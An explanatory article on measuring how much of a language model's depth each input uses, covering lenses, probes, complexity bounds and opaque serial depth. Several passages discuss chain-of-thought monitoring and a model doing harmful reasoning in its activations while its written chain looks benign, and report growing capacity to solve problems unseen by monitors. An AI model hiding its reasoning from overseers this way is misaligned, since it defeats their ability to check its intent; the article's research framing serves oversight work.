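# Measuring how much of a neural network's depth each input uses

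## What it means for an input to use more of a network's depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of similarly built stages called layers. The number of layers is the network's depth. The largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. An ordinary transformer runs every layer for each piece of text, whether the next word is obvious or requires a long calculation. Researchers still ask whether some inputs use more of the network's depth than others, and they measure several different things to find out.

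### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 first converts each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, called the token's embedding. Its 48 layers then change this vector one after another, and an output layer converts the final version into a prediction.

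A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h_{l-1}$ is a token's vector before layer $l$, and $u_l$ is everything that the layer adds, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l$$

and after all $L$ layers

$$h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L.$$

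Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer computes its update from the sum so far, so a change at layer 3 can alter every later update.

The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A run from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model writes longer text by picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the input and running again.

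The same loop underlies chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information only moves up the stack within a single pass, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through written tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a chain of T tokens as T passes in sequence, each with the same fixed number of layers. A longer chain means more passes through the same stack, but not necessarily more use of the layers in each pass. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), Yi Hu, Cai Zhou and Muhan Zhang compared models trained to write long chains of thought with their base models and found no significant difference in the share of the stack that does substantial work.

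### What "using" a layer can mean

If every token passes through every layer, the number of layers run is the same for every input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) refers to a fixed computation budget. One input can then use more depth than another only through differences in what the layers contribute. In models that can vary the number of layers they run, inputs can also differ in that number. The evidence covers three differences: when the prediction settles, which layers the answer depends on, and how many layers run when the number can vary.

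Settling is the easiest to observe. A researcher can apply the output layer to a vector from the middle of the stack (a technique called the logit lens) to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For image classifiers, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, classified each image at every layer by comparing its internal state with those of the training images. They defined prediction depth as the earliest layer from which all later readouts agree with the network's final answer. Predictions settled later for mislabelled or confusing images than for typical ones. For language models, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the first layer at which the intermediate probabilities come within a set distance of the final ones. In a sample answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with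 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign, and the answer itself, settled late.

Measuring dependence requires an intervention. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer, passing its input vector on unchanged, and record what happens to the later layers and to the output. Another method, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run into another to see what information it carries. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, applied both patching and intermediate readouts to the same models, and the two methods did not always agree. In GPT-2 and Pythia models that had undergone a light form of fine-tuning, the readouts settled on the answer to a family-relations puzzle at about the same layer whether the puzzle was short or long. Patching showed that the same models used more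 layers to combine information from different tokens when the puzzle was longer. The readouts alone would have suggested that these models do not adapt their depth to the problem.

A network allocates depth only when something decides how many layers to run for each input. Early-exit methods end a pass once an intermediate prediction meets some criterion, and looped models repeat one block of layers a variable number of times. Researchers can also impose a choice on an ordinary model from outside. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) describes running such models with some layers skipped and others repeated, choosing the layers separately for each input. The models still answered many simple inputs correctly with a short sequence of layers, and harder inputs more often needed an altered sequence. This is evidence about how few layers can suffice for an input, but it doesn't show what the model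 does with its layers in a normal pass.

### A four-layer example

A made-up model shows how far these measurements can diverge on a single input. It has four layers and chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. The lead, defined as the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, starts at zero. Apart from a rescaling step before the output layer, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so each layer's update adds its own amount to the lead.

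| Layer | Adds to the lead | Lead after this layer | Final lead without this layer, other updates held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | +4 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 | +4 |

The right answer takes the lead after layer 2 and keeps it, so judged by the top answer, this input settles at layer 2. But the full model still needs layer 3. Layer 4 subtracts 3 from the lead, so without layer 3 the final lead would be −2 and the rival would win. Layer 4 is unnecessary, since the right answer wins by more without it. A model that can stop early could stop after layer 2 and give the same answer with half the computation, because it would skip both layer 3's addition and layer 4's subtraction.

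The layer at which a prediction settles depends on whether one tracks the top answer or its probability. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the top answer stays the same after layer 2. If that answer's logit lead rises to 4 and then falls back to 1 by the end of the pass, its probability rises to about 98% and falls back to about 73%.

The last column of the table assumes that layer 4 always subtracts 3, but a real layer's output depends on its input. Suppose instead that layer 4 removes three quarters of the lead it receives. In the intact model, the lead is +4 and layer 4 subtracts 3, as before. Without layer 3, the lead is +1, so layer 4 subtracts 0.75, leaving +0.25, and the model still gives the right answer. The direct effect of layer 3 is its effect when the outputs of later layers are held fixed, and its total effect also includes how those layers change in response.

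McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both the direct and total effects of removing a layer from a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the cases they traced, a later attention layer increased its own contribution, which partly compensated for the removal. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score much as layer 4 does here, lowered it less. Any claim that an answer "needs" a layer therefore has to specify how the other layers were allowed to respond to its removal.

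### What a probe can read is a separate matter

People often confuse these quantities with a fourth, the layer at which some fact becomes readable. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. In the example above, a probe might well pick out the right answer after layer 1, while the rival still leads, by using a direction in the vector that affects neither logit. A high score shows that the information is present, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never use it.

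What a probe can read from a layer can differ widely from what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had picked a wrong value from its context, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images and found that swapping states in the middle layers changed the answer, though a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the objects' states, but swapping them had no effect on the answer.

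Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe's input into separate features and deleted some of them from the running model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, while deleting equally small sets that mattered to both probe and model changed up to 27%. In five repeats with a set of 23 features, the gap shrank to 5.9% against 10.5%, so the two groups differ less than the first figures suggest, but deleting the shared features changed more answers every time.

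Settling shares some of this weakness because it is also measured by reading intermediate states without changing them. But it is tied more closely to the model's behaviour, since it uses the model's own output layer and compares intermediate predictions with the model's final one. A probe detects whatever property its designer chose, which can be difficulty itself. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that probes can rank problems by difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The probes work best around layer 30 within one language and around layer 14 when they have to transfer to another. Neither result implies that the model needed more layers for the harder problems.

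### What "hard" can mean

The hypothesis behind most of this research, that harder inputs use more depth, is just as loose at its other end.

A token can be hard to predict because the earlier text doesn't determine it, or because working it out takes a lot of computation. The opening words of a stranger's maths question are hard in the first way, and extra computation would hardly help. The answer may be fully determined by the question and still take work to find. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary training mixes up these two kinds of difficulty, and that models spend layers on getting the probabilities of unpredictable text right. They trained small models without asking them to predict the questions and found that these models used more of their layers on the answers, but they checked this on only four examples.

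An input can also be hard because its answer takes more steps. Curth and colleagues set the number of steps with short stories that chain together 2 to 10 family relations. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. This is about the clearest way to define difficulty by steps, but it is imperfect because a step for the person who wrote the story may not be a step for the model. Adding a sibling to the chain, for instance, usually leaves the answer unchanged.

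"Hard" may also mean that models often fail. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) compares success rates on long command-line tasks with a measure of each task's depth, which is unrelated to network layers. Deeper tasks had lower success rates once the total amount of work was held constant, but the rank correlation across 105 tasks was only −0.31. The difficulty labels that came with automatically generated tasks were barely related to success.

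Several studies of network depth use ready-made difficulty labels. Hu and colleagues treat three benchmarks as three levels of difficulty, from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics, and Csordás and colleagues use, among other things, the levels printed in a mathematics dataset. If the labels do not match what is hard for the model, a finding that depth use stays the same across difficulty levels is difficult to interpret. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* attributes one Llama model's departure from its general trend to such a mismatch. Baldock and colleagues propose prediction depth as a measure of how hard an example is, but under that definition harder inputs settle later by construction. Testing whether harder inputs settle later therefore requires a separate measure of difficulty.

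### Why measure it

The most practical reason to measure depth use is to save computation. If a prediction has settled halfway through the network, the remaining layers could be skipped, provided that the settling can be detected in time. Chen and colleagues instead save computation by abandoning some answers early. They sample several answers to a question, estimate from the beginning of each how many of its tokens settle in late layers, and drop the answers with few. This matched or beat ordinary voting among complete answers with about half the computation.

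Deeper models tend to perform better, with diminishing returns. Csordás and colleagues ask whether the added layers perform new kinds of computation or spread the same kinds over more layers. Answering that question requires evidence about dependence.

The third motive is oversight. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent, but Korbak and colleagues warn that it can look benign while the harmful reasoning happens in the activations, the internal states that never become text. How much reasoning could go unwritten depends on how much the model can compute in a single forward pass. A depth measurement might show that a pass involved an unusual amount of computation, even if it could not show what the computation was about.

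## How much computation a single pass can hold

Within a forward pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a calculation that depends on another's result generally has to happen in a later layer. Each layer processes thousands of numbers for every token in parallel, but a 32-layer network can perform only a limited number of dependent steps, however wide its layers are. This is the theoretical reason to expect harder inputs to need more depth, at least when they are harder because they require more dependent steps.

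Complexity theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class $TC^0$, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. Under widely held but unproven conjectures, $TC^0$ excludes some simple-sounding tasks, including simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states) and deciding whether a route connects two points in a graph. The proofs concern a fixed model on inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish how long a chain of steps a particular 32-layer model can handle.

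### Following a chain in fewer layers than links

Suppose a prompt lists nine boxes in order, A to I, and each box holds a note naming a box. A's note names A itself, and every other note names the box just before it in the list. Someone who starts at I and follows eight notes ends up at A.

The obvious method follows one note per layer. The first layer finds H, the second finds G, and so on until the eighth finds A. A chain of sixteen links would take about sixteen layers.

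A faster method uses every entry in the list. In each layer, attention at each entry looks up the box that entry currently names and copies the name stored there.

| | Entry for E | Entry for G | Entry for I |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | D | F | H |
| After layer 1 | C | E | G |
| After layer 2 | A | C | E |
| After layer 3 | A | A | A |

After layer 1 each entry points to the box two notes away, after layer 2 to the box four away, and after layer 3 to the box eight away. A chain of 8 links therefore takes 3 layers, a chain of 16 takes 4, and a chain of 1,024 takes 10. In general, $k$ links take $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ layers, plus one more lookup to bring the answer to the end of the prompt. Using fewer layers requires more parallel work, since all nine entries do a lookup in every layer although the question concerns only one of them.

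### When depth grows with the logarithm of the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this kind of doubling to solve two broad families of problems. Their model repeats one block of layers a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the input size. With that much depth, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on inputs of any length and decide whether a path connects two vertices of a graph. In the graph construction, each repetition joins the paths found so far into paths up to twice as long.

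For a graph with $n$ vertices, the unrolled model has $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. Thirty-two layers are enough for 128 vertices, and 34 for 256. An ordinary transformer could store the repeated block as separate layers, so the result also applies to models with a fixed number of layers, up to a maximum input size.

The assumptions are generous, though. The graph construction needs $n^3$ blank padding tokens to hold intermediate results, or about 2.1 million for a graph with 128 vertices. Both proofs use an idealised attention that divides its weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, and they let each layer select which parts of the residual stream to read. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

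Merrill and Sabharwal tested trainability on a hard state-tracking task. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and has to give their combined effect after each one. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the length $n$ up to which the best model of each depth $d$ stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fitted the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

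fairly closely ($r^2 = 0.93$). Each doubling of the length took about five more layers, so that 12 layers handle about 55 rearrangements and 24 handle about 310. Width was a poor substitute: in models with 6 layers, doubling it added only about seven rearrangements. Training apparently did find something like the doubling method, at a higher price per doubling than in the boxes example. But each point on the line is a separately trained model. The experiment doesn't show that a single 24-layer model uses fewer of its layers on shorter sequences.

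If a model's measured depth use stays flat as chains get longer, that is only weak evidence against multi-step work. If each doubling takes one layer, going from 8 links to 16 would shift the measurement by a single layer, which is easy to miss in noisy data. If each doubling takes five layers, a researcher would probably notice the shift. A model might also run all its rounds of doubling on every input, so that it would use as many layers on a two-link chain as on a sixteen-link one. The range of chain lengths tested also matters. The family-relations stories of Curth and colleagues have 2 to 10 links, so perfect doubling would take one round for the shortest and four for the longest, but three for everything from 5 to 8.

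Doubling works for chains because a model can combine neighbouring links first, in any grouping. Some problems probably allow no such shortcut. For example, if another widely held conjecture is true, logarithmic depth isn't enough to compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. If a model solved problems of that kind correctly over a wide range of sizes, but used no more depth on large problems than on small ones, that would be much harder to reconcile with it doing the full computation in one pass.

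### Written steps as extra depth

A model that can write down intermediate results has less need of shortcuts. With the boxes, it can write H, then G, then F, and do one lookup per pass. The 2023 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal relates the number of written steps to the problems a transformer can solve:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at most. Their 2025 paper gives a tighter bound, under which such models stay within $TC^0$.
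- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

All of these results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The positive results also assume idealised attention that excludes the current token, and a normalisation step that can pick out part of a vector. The upper limits hold without these architectural assumptions.

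A model can thus split a very hard problem into thousands of easy passes. This complicates the negative findings on adaptive depth. Curth et al. point out that Csordás et al. and Hu et al. both averaged their depth scores over all the tokens of a written answer. That average could stay flat as problems get harder simply because harder problems get longer answers.

### The longest computation nobody can read

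*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through something people can read. In an ordinary language model, only the tokens are readable, so the longest such computation lies within one forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in elementary operations on at most two numbers, rather than in layers, because "layer" means different things in different architectures. Adding four numbers takes two operations in sequence, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$. They define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so they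 calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion).

Those are steps of arithmetic, and a single step of reasoning may take many of them. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

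$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of each token's vector and $S$ the number of tokens. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes $52 + 17 + 17 = 86$ operations. Doubling the length of the text adds just one operation per layer, so the number of layers dominates. Sheffield and colleagues found that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that none of those that write a chain of thought exceeds 17,000.

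Opaque depth could be much greater in other designs. If a model passes internal vectors instead of text from one step to the next, its opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. It also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the bound on its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, and at 1.1 times if they can.

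Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on the number of sequential operations a model can perform in a single pass. It depends on the architecture and the length of the text, so two prompts of equal length have the same depth even if one is a nursery rhyme missing its next word and the other is a multiplication problem with large numbers. It can be used to rule out a computation that needs more sequential operations than the model has, but it doesn't measure how much of that capacity a particular input uses.

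### What models solve without writing anything down

Behavioural tests give a lower bound on the limit. If a model answers correctly with no written working, and hasn't memorised the answer or guessed, then the necessary computation fitted into its forward passes.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and required models to reply immediately with a number. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got 45% right, and 91% when it could reason in writing first. He avoided several better-known sets because the model scored 80–90% on them regardless of difficulty, which suggests memorisation.

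Greenblatt then added meaningless text between the problem and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and Opus 4.5's score rose to 51%. Strings of dots, placeholder Latin, and repeating the problem worked about as well. Filler gives the layers more positions where they can work in parallel, like the padding tokens in the graph proof, but it adds no layers and carries no written result back to the bottom of the stack. *Reading Between the Dots* supports parallel work as the explanation for the benefit in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Transplanting the stored internal states at the filler positions from one question to another swapped the answers. So on some problems, the models were limited by how much they could compute in parallel as well as by depth. It is unclear from Greenblatt's data whether the benefit is confined to arithmetic.

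His second test, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, is closer to the boxes example. Each question chains facts together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" With filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and every model was at or near chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

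A low score on multi-step questions may reflect how a model stores or retrieves facts, so failures around the fourth step are weak evidence by themselves that these models have run out of layers. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It evidently had enough depth for four dependent lookups, at least when it could find each fact by matching text. How a model learned its facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could not chain two of them, but could sometimes chain an invented fact with a natural one.

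The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured a much larger capacity. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

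Greater depth could explain part of that jump. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. They think it may still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's most capable models just before Astra. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better next-token prediction in the base model. Minutes of a student's time can't be converted into layers, so we can't tell from these figures how much of Astra's gain comes from a deeper pass and how much from better use of each layer.

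## Reading the model's prediction at every layer

To measure how differently a model processes two inputs of equal length, researchers have to examine its activations within the forward pass. The approach that needs the least compute is to convert the residual stream after each layer into a next-token prediction. A token's settling depth is the layer at which these predictions come within a stated threshold of the final one. The three main conversion methods can give very different settling depths for the same prediction.

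### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to a token's vector $h_l$ after layer $l$. With "norm" for the rescaling step and $W_U$ for the output matrix, the formula is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The model's actual prediction also includes the updates from all the layers that follow:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l + u_{l+1} + \dots + u_L)\big)$$

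Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting the updates from later layers to zero.

The result isn't guaranteed to make sense. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then show nonsense until the last layer. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why real models mostly don't do this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so leaving a direction unchanged is easier than changing it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

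In GPT-2 the readouts typically start as nonsense, or as a word of roughly the right kind, and gradually improve. For a passage about a "model with 175" billion parameters, the readout after "175" was "million" for some layers and ended as a comma. Another example doesn't fit the idea that easy predictions settle early. The text mentions what people mean when they say "plasma", then repeats the phrase up to the point where "plasma" should come again. Copying the word looks easy, but "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers.

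A late appearance like that can mean that the model worked out the answer late, or that the lens could not read it earlier. The second explanation is a serious possibility for some models, because Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the top readout in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They also measured bias, the gap between the average probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item and the average in the model's final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B this was 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models. On a model like GPT-Neo, the logit lens would make almost every token appear to settle late.

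### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced part of the problem to drift: the directions that carry information change gradually from layer to layer, so the output matrix misreads early vectors. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

They leave the model unchanged and train only the corrections, on about 66 million tokens of text. The training brings the readout closer to the model's own final prediction by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. It doesn't use the true next token, so it doesn't push the lens to learn facts about the text that the model itself doesn't use. The corrected readouts had much less bias and predicted text better at every depth. Corrections trained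 on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

But the training objective creates an error in the opposite direction, because it rewards the lens for predicting the final answer from any clues in the early vector, whether or not the model has reached that answer yet. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts with a known intermediate step. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. They suspect that the lens infers what kind of word the answer will be and then outputs the most likely word of that kind.

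In roughly the first third of the network, the trained matrix $A_l$ did almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. Since $b_l$ is the same for every input, that advantage doesn't reflect what the model is computing about any particular one.

The tuned lens has some causal support. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most influence its readout and deleted them from the running model. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. This shows that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't show at which layer the model turned that information into an answer.

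### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained correction with a measured one. They ask how a small change to a token's vector at layer $l$ would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. For small changes the answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. It differs from one context to the next, so they average it over positions and over a thousand text samples:

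$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the vector's position and $t'$ is $t$ or any later position. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also describes the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that averages separately over eight clusters of similar vectors and gives more weight to clusters whose readouts reveal known intermediate steps.

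Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens shows what a vector makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily as the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout changed across the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers.

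This makes the Jacobian lens good at finding intermediate steps but bad at showing when the next-token prediction settles. It recovered known intermediate concepts more often than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts, and swapping one concept for another along its directions changed the model's answer more often. But it was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token output, and its match improves steeply only in the last few layers. A settling depth based on it would therefore be late for most tokens, including easy ones. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is nothing there to read or the lens fails to read it.

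They also don't know how well the findings carry over to smaller models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post, reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

### Which words settle early

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the first layer at which the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction.

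Function words, which hold a sentence together grammatically, became the top prediction at much earlier layers than content words did. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. At layer 10, the models' top prediction matched their final one nearly twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

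A second experiment used factual prompts with answers of one to three tokens, such as the location of the Statue of Liberty. When an answer had more than one token, the first took the most layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the tokens of a three-token answer emerged at around layers 27, 20 and 12, while one-token answers emerged at around layer 15. This makes sense if choosing an answer is harder than completing it, since "City" is easy to guess after "New York".

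But the averages for different token positions come from different sets of answers. For two-token answers, Pythia's first-token average covers 353 prompts and its second-token average covers 2,085. The averages also include only correct answers. When Gupta and colleagues looked at wrong answers, later tokens still tended to emerge at earlier layers than the first, but the first token of multi-token answers no longer took more layers to emerge than one-token answers did.

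The third experiment used tasks with a fixed set of answers. On multiple-choice questions, the options A to D rose to the top of the readout in the first half of the network, and the later layers chose among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without a lens by copying a vector from a sentiment task, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it past a certain layer. In three of the four models, that switch came at about the layer where the lens showed all the options on top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed them on top only at a later layer than the switch, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top.

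### How far frequency explains it

Function words are also the most frequent words, and this could account for much of the result. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top readouts in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of those early readouts changed by the final layer. They explain the pattern as a sensible default, since a common word is the best guess before the model has gathered any context.

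A default prediction at early layers can by itself produce the gap between word classes. For example, a model might work out every word at layer 20, while the lens shows "the" at every earlier layer. When the final prediction is "the", it would rank first from layer 1, while a noun would rank first only from layer 20. Determiners would then seem to need one layer and nouns twenty, although the model worked out both at layer 20.

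Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each token reached the top, and found the same order of word classes. This rules out the possibility that function words merely pass through the top early and then drop out for a while. It doesn't solve the problem of defaults, because in the imaginary model "the" never leaves the top when it is the right answer. Their sentiment task has a similar problem. On average, "positive" led the readout until the last layer, so a positive review would tend to look settled long before a negative one.

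They tested whether the tuned lens itself was creating the early preference for common words. First, they compared its average probability for each token with the model's final average, and the two matched. But a lens with no information about the input would also match, because a lens that has to give the same distribution every time minimises its training error by giving each token its average final probability. Second, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common readout in the early layers. This is better evidence that the preference doesn't come from an imbalance in training, but it doesn't show whether the readout responds to the input or comes largely from the constant $b_l$, as it did in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5.

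The first-layer readouts must carry some information about the input. Nearly a quarter of Pythia's were less common tokens, and about a fifth of the common ones matched the final prediction, which is probably more than always predicting "the" would achieve. With the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early vectors. Whatever the cause, the model's apparent predictions in its first few layers depend heavily on the lens.

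*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project that used the plain logit lens, found the same order of word classes in 2,500 sentences analysed with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 22, determiners and prepositions at 25, nouns and verbs at 27, and proper nouns at 28. The gap between determiners and nouns was about two layers, compared with about fifteen in the larger models.

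The two results aren't directly comparable. Rathi left out tokens that settled before layer 10, because the logit lens is unreliable there, which would hide most of a difference like the one Gupta and colleagues found. Rathi also tracked the word that came next in the text rather than the model's prediction. For 81% of verbs, compared with 33% of determiners, that word was not the top prediction at any layer, so the late average for verbs mostly describes words the model failed to predict.

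Neither study compares function words and content words of equal frequency. A study could compare rare prepositions such as "amid" with common nouns such as "time", or test the same word in contexts that make it obvious and contexts that don't. Until someone does this, I would treat the gap as good evidence that common, predictable tokens become readable early, but weak evidence that nouns and verbs require more computation.

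### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues turn settling depth into a score for a whole answer. They use the plain logit lens and compare the distribution $p_l$ at each layer with the final distribution $p_L$ by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_l = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_l)$$

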